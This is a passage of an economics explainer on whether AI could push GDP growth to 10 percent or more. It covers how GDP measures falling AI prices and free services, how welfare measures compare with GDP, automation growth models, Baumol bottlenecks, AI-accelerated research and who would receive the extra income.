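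| 30% for ten years, then 3% | 14 | 16 | 25 |

A single year of 30 percent growth would be unprecedented for a large economy. But if that economy then grew 3 percent a year, one that started at the same size and grew a steady 5 percent would overtake it in the thirteenth year, and one growing 7 percent would do so in the seventh.

A gradual start to fast growth shrinks the eventual size of the economy less than an early end does. If growth takes ten years to climb from 3 to 10 percent, the economy ends up about a quarter smaller than if it had grown 10 percent throughout, which puts it roughly three years behind. If growth starts at 10 percent but falls back to 3 after ten years, the economy is almost three quarters smaller by year 30 than if growth had stayed at 10 percent.

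Past booms were mostly short, with a median length of nine years among those that Pritchett and Summers listed. If an AI boom of 10 percent a year lasted that long and growth then returned to 3 percent, the economy would be 4.4 times its starting size after 30 years, about the same as with steady growth of 5 percent.

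## What real GDP would miss or overstate

Thirty years of 10 percent growth would make real GDP 17 times as large. Living standards could rise by more than that, especially if AI made many useful things almost free, or by much less if most of the extra output were data centres, chips and robots.

### How price weights change the growth rate

Haircuts and computers have no common unit, so statisticians use prices to add them together. Until 1996, American statisticians used prices from a single base year, which works badly when some prices collapse. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American growth in 1998 using several base years. It was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Computing power was far more expensive in 1970 than in 1998, so at 1970 prices the computers of 1998 were an enormous part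 of output.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, now uses prices from both of the years it is comparing. If $p$ is a good's price and $q$ its quantity, growth in year $t$ is

$$1+g_t = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p_{t-1}\,q_t}{\sum p_{t-1}\,q_{t-1}} \times \frac{\sum p_t\,q_t}{\sum p_t\,q_{t-1}}}\,,$$

where each sum runs over all goods. The first fraction is growth at last year's prices and the second is growth at this year's. Multiplying the yearly results together, or "chaining" them, gives growth over longer periods. As a rough rule, a good's contribution to growth is its own growth rate times its share of total spending.

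Suppose AI services start at 10 percent of spending, and everything else grows 2 percent a year at steady prices. Each year, the quantity of AI services doubles and their price falls 60 percent, so spending on them shrinks by a fifth.

| Year | AI share of spending the year before (%) | Growth, chained (%) | Growth at starting prices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 19.5 |
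| 5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 62.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 98.0 |

AI services add about 7 percentage points to chained GDP growth in the first year and less than 1 in the tenth, even though their quantity doubles every year. After ten years, that quantity has risen 1,024-fold. Chained GDP is then 1.6 times its starting level, while GDP measured at the starting prices is 103 times its starting level.

The chained figure is more sensible. A price roughly measures what one more unit is worth to buyers. By year ten the price of AI services has fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its starting level, so doubling the supply then adds little value. The first few units people use may still be worth a great deal to them, but the price does not reflect that.

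GDP growth in this example depends on how spending responds to the falling price. If the price halves each year, spending on AI holds steady and GDP grows 8.3 percent in year ten. If the price falls 30 percent a year, AI takes up nearly two thirds of spending by year nine and GDP grows 62 percent in year ten. Soaring AI output would therefore produce measured growth of 10 percent only if people kept spending a large part of their income on AI, or if AI sped up the production of other things, which slow sectors could limit.

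Chaining also makes it easy to miscalculate AI's contribution, because chained components do not add up to the chained total. Subtracting real AI spending from real GDP is therefore the wrong way to find how fast the rest of the economy grew. Whelan warned against doing the same with computers. For 1996–98, subtracting real computer output understates growth outside computing, putting it at 2.1 percent a year when the whole economy grew 3.8 percent a year.

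### The price of light

Price weights depend on accurate prices. Statisticians can track the price of a candle or a light bulb from year to year, but they can easily miss the gain when people switch from candles to bulbs. William Nordhaus avoided this problem by pricing the light itself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he used light meters to measure the light from wood fires and oil lamps.

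Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood produced about 1,000 lumen-hours of light. A candle gives 13 lumens, so it would have to burn for 77 hours to produce as much. A modern bulb is almost 100 times as bright as a candle and produces that much light in less than an hour.

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated the price of light back to Babylonian times and compared it with a traditional price index. Since the start of the nineteenth century, the traditional index had understated the growth of lighting output by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or 3.5 to 4 percent a year.

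Light is an extreme case, chosen partly because it is easy to measure. Haircuts, for example, have changed much less since 1800. If goods with errors as large as light's made up a tenth of spending, total growth would be about 0.4 percentage points a year higher than measured. The 2 percent growth of American output per person also has errors of this kind, so a measured 10 percent would understate growth by more than usual only if AI brought new and better goods faster than in the past.

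Statisticians have since got better at this, at least for computers. In the mid-1980s the BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality, so a faster machine at the same price counts as more output. AI services need similar treatment. If a chatbot subscription stays at 20 dollars a month while the model gets much better, and statisticians treat the subscription as the same product, none of the improvement appears in real GDP.

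### Free services and AI at home

A free service has a price of zero, so it gets no weight in real GDP. Economists can instead estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) propose a companion to GDP that includes this surplus. They ran experiments that gave people a reason to state their true valuations, and estimated that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth and that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points.

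Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American chatbot users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, offering each person one amount between 1 and 500 dollars. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would have needed 98 dollars in July 2025 and 124.50 dollars in March 2026. They multiplied these values by the number of adult users to estimate an annual consumer surplus of 116 billion dollars in 2025 and 172 billion in 2026. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at 183 billion in July 2026. The latest increase came entirely from new users, since the average valuation fell slightly.

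These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value the tools highly. The median user in March 2026 would have given them up for about 11 dollars. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they would really lose access. On the other hand, 12 percent of users refused even 500 dollars, and the calculation leaves out any value above that amount. Almost half of respondents use the tools for work, so some of the benefit may already be in GDP as higher output.

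The surplus from chatbots grew by 67 billion dollars in a year, or about 0.2 percent of American GDP. That is a lot for one product, but the surplus would have to grow nearly 40 times as fast to make up the difference between 2 and 10 percent growth.

Government statisticians would probably not count the surplus anyway, because GDP records what people pay or what things cost to make. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, stay within those rules by treating free content as barter, in which users watch advertisements or give up personal data in exchange for the content, and valuing it at its cost of production. They count free chatbots as marketing for the paid versions. Counting all free content this way, from television to web search and AI, would have added 0.09 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2022 and 0.22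 points a year from 2022 to 2025.

Much of this effect depends on how Nakamura and colleagues estimate prices. Free content added 0.03 percentage points a year to growth in money terms over 2015–2025, but 0.15 points to real growth, because they estimate that its price fell quickly. They describe their results as preliminary.

How an AI service enters GDP also depends on who buys it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT subscription, which counts as consumption when a person buys it. When a company buys one for its employees, the subscription is a cost of producing something else and raises GDP only if the company then produces more.

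GDP excludes unpaid work at home, even when AI makes it faster. People do online chores such as job hunting and travel planning 76 to 176 percent more efficiently with generative AI, according to Stanford (2026). At those rates, two hours of chores would take 43 to 68 minutes. If people spend the saved time with friends, GDP does not change. GDP can fall if a family asks a chatbot for tax advice instead of paying an accountant, unless the family spends the money it saves on something else.

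The BEA has tracked household production in a supplementary account for nearly 30 years (BEA, *Research Spotlight*), so the gains can still be recorded. But most forecasts of AI's effects leave them out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for example, assigns no value to AI's use at home.

### When output grows faster than living standards

GDP includes investment, but people live on what they consume, including public services such as schools. Suppose the United States grew 10 percent a year for a decade while investment rose from about 21 percent of output to the 46 percent that such growth would need. GDP would rise 2.6-fold, but consumption would rise only 1.8-fold, or 5.9 percent a year. Consumption could grow as fast as GDP once investment's share stopped rising, provided that the new data centres and robots eventually produced things people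 want.

Some of that investment would only replace capital that had worn out or become obsolete. Such replacement already takes about 13 percent of American output, and an AI boom could raise that figure because chips become obsolete much faster than buildings. If the share of capital that needs replacing each year rose from 3.9 to 10 percent and the ratio of capital to output stayed the same, replacement would take a third of output. GDP includes this spending, while net domestic product leaves it out.

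In an extreme case, GDP could grow quickly while people's consumption grows slowly. For example, half of the economy might consist of robots that build more robots and the factories to make them, growing 18 percent a year, while the other half serves people and grows 2 percent. GDP would grow 10 percent in the first year. If relative prices stayed the same, after ten years GDP would be 3.2 times as large and growing about 15 percent a year, but people would consume only 22 percent more. The new robots and factories would add to GDP because they count as investment, whatever they are for. Trade between AI-run companies would not have this effect by itself, because statisticians subtract what firms buy from each other and use up.

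Investors would normally stop paying for factories that never made anything they wanted. But if owners kept reinvesting their profits, hoping for a larger payoff later, the figures could look like this for many years.

GDP also rises when people pay to protect themselves from harm or to repair the damage. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that accidents, pollution and natural disasters can increase GDP through spending on repairs and clean-up. If AI made online fraud easier, households might pay more for protection without becoming any safer, and their spending would still count as extra consumption.

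Statisticians also do not subtract environmental damage from GDP. Japan's GDP during its boom included the chemicals made at a plant in Minamata, with no deduction for the people poisoned by the plant's mercury. If new power stations for data centres polluted the air, their output would also count in full.

### A broader measure of welfare

In *Beyond GDP?* (2010), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combine consumption, life expectancy, leisure and inequality into one number. They imagine someone who will live as a randomly chosen person in a given country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, be overworked or idle, or die young. The number is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States equally attractive.

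In a simplified version, that fraction $\lambda$ for country $i$ is

$$\ln \lambda_i = \frac{e_i - e_{US}}{e_{US}}\,u_i + \ln\frac{c_i}{c_{US}} + \left[v(\ell_i) - v(\ell_{US})\right] - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_{US}^2\right).$$

Here $e$ is life expectancy, $u$ the value of a year of life, $c$ average consumption, $v(\ell)$ the value of leisure and $\sigma$ the spread of consumption across people. Inequality lowers the result because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has a lot.

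Their main estimates use household surveys, which also let them account for how unevenly working hours are spread. The figures below are for years between 2003 and 2008. Hours are averaged over the whole population, including children and retired people.

| | GDP per person (US = 100) | Consumption as % of GDP | Life expectancy (years) | Hours worked per person a year | Welfare (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
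| United States | 100 | 90 | 77.4 | 877 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 82 | 78.7 | 579 | 97 |
| France | 67 | 79 | 80.1 | 535 | 92 |
| Russia | 37 | 73 | 67.1 | 753 | 21 |
| Brazil | 17 | 87 | 71.2 | 831 | 11 |
| China | 10 | 66 | 71.7 | 888 | 6 |

French consumption per person was only 60 percent of the American level. Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each added about 10 percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92 percent of the American level. China was further behind in welfare than in income, mostly because so much of its output went into investment. Jones and Klenow point out that their measure can understate welfare in a country whose investment will raise consumption later.

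Across the whole range of countries, GDP per person is still a good rough guide to welfare, with a correlation of 0.98. But it can be far off for an individual country. The median gap between the two measures was 35 percent in the 13 countries studied.

Welfare grew faster than GDP in most of the countries studied. In seven countries with data from the 1980s or early 1990s to the mid-2000s, it grew 3.1 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent for income. Longer lives explain nearly all of the difference. Russia came closest to 10 percent growth, with income per person rising 9.2 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, but welfare rose 8.1 percent a year. Russians were living longer, but they were also working more, and consumption fell from 84 to 75 percent of output. Russia was recovering from an economic collapse, so its boom had little in common with one that AI might cause, but it shows that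 welfare can grow more slowly than income when growth is very fast.

If AI greatly improved medicine, welfare by this measure could grow much faster than GDP. In the comparison with France, each extra year of life expectancy is worth as much as about 6 percent more consumption. At that rate, if AI added one year to life expectancy every year for a decade, welfare would grow about 6 percentage points a year faster than consumption, even if the treatments cost almost nothing and barely affected GDP.

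That calculation depends heavily on the value Jones and Klenow place on life, which they set at 6 million dollars for the remaining years of a 40-year-old American. If they use 5 million instead, the median gap between welfare and income falls from 35 to 30 percent. They also apply one set of preferences to every country and leave out illness, the environment, public safety and political freedom.

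### What to check beside the headline rate

Consumption per person is the first figure to compare with GDP per person. If consumption grows much more slowly for a few years, the country may be investing for later. But if the gap lasts a decade or more, people are getting much less from the boom than the GDP growth rate suggests. The consumption figure should include public services, because otherwise a country that pays for health care through taxes will look poorer than it is.

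Average consumption can rise even if most people gain nothing, so we also need median income, the income of the household in the middle. If nine households earn 50,000 dollars each and a tenth earns 550,000, doubling the richest household's income raises average income by 55 percent and leaves the median unchanged. Any shift of income from workers to owners of capital could have a similar effect.

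Life expectancy captures some of the most valuable things AI might do. It usually does so with a delay, because new treatments take time to test and to reach patients. It can also jump for unrelated reasons, as it did when the pandemic ended.

Hours worked per person show whether people are earning more by working more. A fall in hours is good if people are choosing shorter weeks but bad if they cannot find work, so it can be interpreted only alongside the unemployment rate. None of these four series would capture much of the value of free AI services, for which surveys like those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues are still the best evidence.

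## The argument that AI could bring double-digit growth, premise by premise

People who expect AI to bring growth of 10 percent a year or more mostly rely on the same argument. First, AI systems and robots become able to do most of the work that people do now. Investors can then add workers by building machines, which is much quicker than raising and educating children. The extra machines produce more output, and some of that output pays for more machines. AI also speeds up research, so the machines keep getting better.

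Economists who doubt the conclusion accept much of the logic. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They doubt that all the premises will hold in a real economy that soon.

### Why replacing labour changes the arithmetic

In a standard growth model, output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, capital $K$ and labour $L$:

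$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}.$$

If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26 percent, and doubling output takes eight times the capital. Davidson explains that if a firm keeps buying machines without hiring anyone, its workers will eventually be too busy with the machines they already run to use new ones.

With $s$ again the share of output that goes into investment and $\delta$ the share of capital that wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

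$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta.$$

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an investment rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent a year and capital worth 2.5 years of output. At those values, capital grows 3 percent a year.

Suppose the country raises investment to 37.5 percent of output. Capital at first grows 10 percent a year, but this adds only 2.3 percentage points to output growth. Because capital is growing faster than output, investing the same share of output adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock each year, and growth gradually returns to 3 percent. Output ends up about 37 percent higher than it would have been, which is a level effect.

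Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. New machines no longer need people to run them, so doubling the machines doubles output. If each dollar of capital produces $B$ dollars of output a year, then

$$Y = BK \qquad \text{and} \qquad g = sB - \delta.$$

The table works out the growth rate for several cases, with no growth in population and no improvement in technology.

| Share of output invested (%) | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Capital that wears out each year (%) | Growth (% a year) |
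|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 10 | 30 |

Even with full automation, the economy would grow 3 percent a year, as it does now, if the investment rate and output per dollar of capital stayed the same. Reaching 10 percent would take a higher investment rate, more output per dollar of capital, or both. Computer chips make this harder because they become obsolete so quickly.

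Better technology has a much stronger effect once machines do all the work. If research raises $B$ by 5 percent a year, starting from the first row of the table, growth rises from about 8 percent to about 16 percent after 14 years. Growth speeds up because every improvement also makes future investment more productive.

### What the published models find

In a 2021 report, Davidson examined whether world output could grow more than 30 percent a year by 2100. One argument was that AI could restart the feedback between output and new ideas that sped up growth before about 1880. Another used the models economists built to explain steady growth since 1900. Most of them produced explosive growth when Davidson changed them so that capital could easily replace labour. Davidson concluded that such growth was plausible but far from certain, and thought stagnation was also quite plausible because slower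 population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group, calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, they assume constant technology, give labour a weight of 0.7 in production, and let investors buy either AI workers or ordinary capital. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker, $c$, satisfies

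$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7} \text{ dollars.}$$

With 20 percent of output invested, the limit is about 15,000 dollars. To find the actual cost, Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{22}$ calculations a year. Computer hardware at the time provided about $2 \times 10^{18}$ calculations a year per dollar. Enough hardware to match the brain would therefore also cost about 15,000 dollars, so 30 percent growth was just achievable.

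Growth of 10 percent is much easier to reach. In the same model, an AI worker can cost up to about 72,000 dollars if nothing wears out, or about 27,000 dollars if machines and AI workers lose 10 percent of their value each year.

These limits depend on the estimate for the brain, which is very uncertain. If matching a worker takes ten times as much computing, 30 percent growth would require investing all output. Growth of 10 percent would require investing a third of it, before allowing for wear. The 15,000 dollars also covers only computing, and a machine doing the work of a builder or a nurse would need hands as well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect physical production to speed up too. They argue that a burst of new technology would probably lead to an explosive expansion of industry, with robots and factories multiplying quickly.

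Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also mention an older model by Robin Hanson, in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent once machines do most jobs.

Epoch AI later built a larger model called GATE, in which investment in chips and AI research determines how many tasks AI can do. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that with GATE's default settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. But those settings also gave growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

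They therefore added three assumptions that slow growth. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, world growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

That result depends on very large investment. Under GATE's default settings, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, one of the largest at the time, had commitments of 500 billion dollars. The constraints on research and investors lower the optimal figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investment is so much lower, including regulation and the unknown cost of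 automating physical work, but cannot say which matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is also a reason to distrust the model, since its predicted growth comes from that investment.

GATE also leaves out robotics and the time firms need to adopt new technology, both of which would slow growth. But it also leaves out growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which would speed growth up.

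### Fast automation across the whole economy

Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth soon. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what it automates. Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. And AI must automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

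If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33 percent. But they are not independent, because AI that could do research would also help to automate other work. The last premise may not be necessary for 10 percent growth, since the simple model above reaches that rate with no new technology, but the other four are harder to do without.

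Physical and personal work is an obvious obstacle to fast automation. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. AI may also take over parts of office jobs without replacing the people who do them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes how accounting software took over bookkeeping clerks' simpler tasks, which changed the value of the expertise that remained.

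Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, goes too far in arguing that explosive growth would require adoption without friction, with data centres getting permits at once and businesses changing their methods immediately. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years in adding AI workers reduced growth only slightly. Delays of several decades, like those in adopting steam and electricity, would matter much more.

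In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about whether such delays will recur. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed many costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI that could do everything a person can would fit into existing firms more easily, much as a new employee does. This is a good argument if AI can do a whole job, but if it can do only four fifths of the job, the firm still has to work out who does the rest. Moll and Imas warn that adding AI is different from adding a million workers.

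Regulation could also slow automation. Erdil and Besiroglu think preventing explosive growth through regulation would generally take lasting global coordination, which would be hard to maintain as AI becomes cheaper to train. But a country can slow its own growth without other countries' agreement. If American law required a human doctor, lawyer or driver, automation elsewhere would do little to speed up those parts of the American economy.

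Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast automation has progressed. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several industries and estimate what share of them machines did each year. For American business as a whole, they put the share at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same task. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

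So automation may already be the main source of growth, yet growth has not sped up. When Jones and Tonetti project the same pattern forward, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In a simulation where machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. But that simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, more than twice the actual rate, so the economy is already well behind it.

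The measurements behind both projections are shaky. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines over people falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti call this part of their method "heroic" and their numbers preliminary.

### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it cannot improve, such as nursing and home repairs. If the two are poor substitutes, an abundance of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simple way to describe this is

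$$Y = \frac{2}{1/X + 1/Z},$$

where $X$ is the output of the half that AI improves and $Z$ is the output of the other half. Both start at 100.

| Output of the AI half | Output of the other half | Total output | AI half's share of spending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 9 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Even with unlimited productivity in half the economy, total output only doubles. The half that does not improve is a bottleneck.

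The last column shows what economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's day, but their pay has risen because they could earn more in other jobs. So live music has become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. In the same way, as AI makes some things cheap, spending shifts towards the things it cannot improve. Those things become a larger share of GDP, and total growth falls towards their slower rate.

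The size of the limit depends on how easily one kind of output can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. The example above uses $\sigma = 0.5$, and lower values mean poorer substitutes. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $a$ of spending, and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of

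$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

| Tasks AI does with unlimited productivity | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The results depend so heavily on $\sigma$ that the choice of its value nearly settles the argument. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and GATE's default works out at about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti also cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the substitution between capital and labour. Nobody has measured it for an economy in which AI does a large share of the work.

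Computers are the best evidence that bottlenecks matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Despite that increase, American growth stayed near 2 percent.

Besiroglu had two answers to this objection. The first is that workers can move to the tasks AI can't do. If AI takes over half the tasks in the example above, and the people and equipment it frees are just as productive in the other half, that half doubles its output and total output rises fourfold. Besiroglu estimated that AI could raise output 10- to 100-fold even if it could never do a quarter of all tasks. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and workers and equipment lose no productivity when they move, the gain is 16-fold, so the estimate is possible.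 But a former programmer will not be as good a nurse as someone who trained for it, and such losses would make the gain smaller.

The second answer is that bottlenecks attract investment. As nursing and repairs become relatively expensive, inventors have more to gain from automating them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for leaving this out. In their model, new ideas help with every task, and researchers cannot target the worst bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding to the model a stock of digital workers that grows with AI investment.

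Clancy replied that both things have happened before. Dockworkers and human calculators moved to other jobs when machines replaced them, and rising wages gave firms ever stronger reasons to automate what was left, yet growth stayed the same. This is strong evidence that slow, partial automation won't speed up growth, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over most tasks within a decade or two.

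Some work that only people do may not be a bottleneck. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes work that is essential for continued growth from "accessory" work that is not. If computers can do all the essential work, output grows with computing power even if people keep some accessory jobs. For example, people might always prefer human actors, but a shortage of actors would not hold back the production of food or medicine.

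A bottleneck limits the total gain, but growth can still be very fast on the way to that limit. If AI doubled output over ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, enough to raise it from 3 percent to 10 percent. The same doubling over 30 years would add 2.4 points. Erdil and Besiroglu count a short burst of this kind as one of three ways AI could cause explosive growth.

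Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent growth is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, although they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They add that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its most extreme scenario. The table uses the formula above to estimate how much of the economy AI would have to make almost free within 15 years to reach their baseline or 10 percent growth, if growth would otherwise be 2 percent.

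| Average growth over 15 years (% a year) | Share of the economy, $\sigma = 0.3$ (%) | Share, $\sigma = 0.5$ (%) | Share, $\sigma = 0.5$ and freed workers and equipment move perfectly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 57 | 30 | 17 |
| 7 | 81 | 51 | 30 |
| 10 | 93 | 68 | 43 |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy. Automating all of it could be enough for 4.5 percent growth, or 7 percent if workers are very mobile. Even in the most favourable case, 10 percent growth would also require automating a good deal of physical work.

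Land and raw materials could be bottlenecks too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. At 3.5 percent growth, the economy would reach that size in about a century, and at 10 percent in 36 years. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue from physical limits rarely specify how much growth those limits would allow. An economy could grow by using different materials or producing more services, but at 10 percent growth it would have about a third as long to make the change.

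### Buyers, investors and cyberattacks

Firms will not build machines unless they expect someone to buy what the machines make. If AI reduced wages, many households would have less to spend, and rich owners might save most of their gains. Their savings could still create demand by paying for new factories and data centres, but only while investors expected these to earn money eventually.

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could raise saving by shifting wealth to people who save a lot. It could also lower saving, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell and Imas, who works on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely.

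The amount and timing of investment look like a more serious problem. Raising American investment from 21 to 30 percent of output would take about $2.9 trillion more a year, and firms would have to spend much of it before the fast growth arrived. Investors who were unsure whether AI would automate most work would probably wait to find out, which would delay the growth.

Cyberattacks would have to be very destructive to prevent 10 percent growth by themselves. An attack that shut down 5 percent of the economy for a month would cost about 0.4 percent of a year's output. If attacks destroyed 2 percent of all capital every year, they would lower growth by 2 percentage points in the fully automated model, just as faster wear would. Growth would also fall from 10 to 8.5 percent if a country that invested 30 percent of its output had to spend a tenth of that investment on security.

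A much larger disaster is possible. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. He argues that bottlenecks make AI's dangers arrive sooner than its benefits, because fast growth requires improving nearly every link in a chain of production, while an attacker needs to break only one.

### How much AI could speed up research

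A century of technological progress in ten years would be enough for double-digit growth, provided that firms could put the new technology to use as fast as it appeared. If TFP normally grows 1 percent a year, it rises 2.7-fold in a century. To rise that much in a decade, it would have to grow about 10.5 percent a year.

Ideas keep getting harder to find, so research effort would have to grow about 35 percent a year to sustain that pace, by Bloom and colleagues' estimates. Human research effort grows far more slowly, but AI has been improving much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing used to train the leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods made that computing about three times as effective each year, and improvements after training added roughly another factor of three. If AI could do every part of research, research effort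 would easily grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

Automated research would also reinforce automated production. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as $Y = A K^{b}$, where $b$ measures how much output rises with capital. Based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology $A$ by $2^{0.32}$. Growth then keeps accelerating if

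$$b + 0.32 > 1.$$

In today's economy, $b$ is about one third, so the sum is about 0.65 and growth does not accelerate. If machines could do all the work, $b$ could be close to 1. Doubling all inputs, including those used in research, would then eventually raise output 2.5-fold, enough to more than double the inputs again. Growth would accelerate as long as $b$ is above 0.68, so production would not have to scale up perfectly.

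The argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all of research, which has its own bottlenecks. Clancy explained this with a model based on Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. In Clancy's version, an invention requires many tasks, such as forming theories, running experiments and working out how to manufacture the product. If machines do half of these tasks instantly, and the researchers they replace move to the other half, inventions arrive twice as fast.

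Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that a one-time doubling of research effort eventually raises total factor productivity (TFP) by only about 25 percent, and the boost to growth fades. A tenfold increase in effort would roughly double TFP. For growth to stay much faster, AI would have to automate research tasks at an ever faster rate, or automate all of them. In Clancy's model, automating 1 percent of tasks a year only offsets the rising difficulty of research and keeps growth at 2 percent.

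By 2026, AI had made progress on some of these tasks. Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, and cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, a result about the equations that describe how fluids move. Jones thinks the first step towards faster growth is already under way, with AI making programmers more productive. Coey describes AI as becoming roughly a digital worker in software engineering, but has only anecdotes about how much it helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

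MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in mathematics and software, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Jones also notes that people still decide which hypotheses to test. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it can do the thinking that research needs, but it gives little reason to expect new drugs, materials and machines to arrive ten times as fast.

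Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry expect such fast growth partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. Software is changing faster than almost anything else, but it makes up only about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones, who took a job at Anthropic after finishing the article, thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the remaining bottlenecks, but he expects that to take decades.

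## Who would receive the extra income

Workers' total pay equals GDP multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. If the economy grows fast enough, workers can earn more even as their share shrinks. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, calculates how far the share could fall before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. It assumes a starting share of 60 percent and growth of 2 percent a year per person without AI. If AI raised growth to 10 percent for ten years, workers would break even at a labour share of 28 percent. The table extends the calculation.

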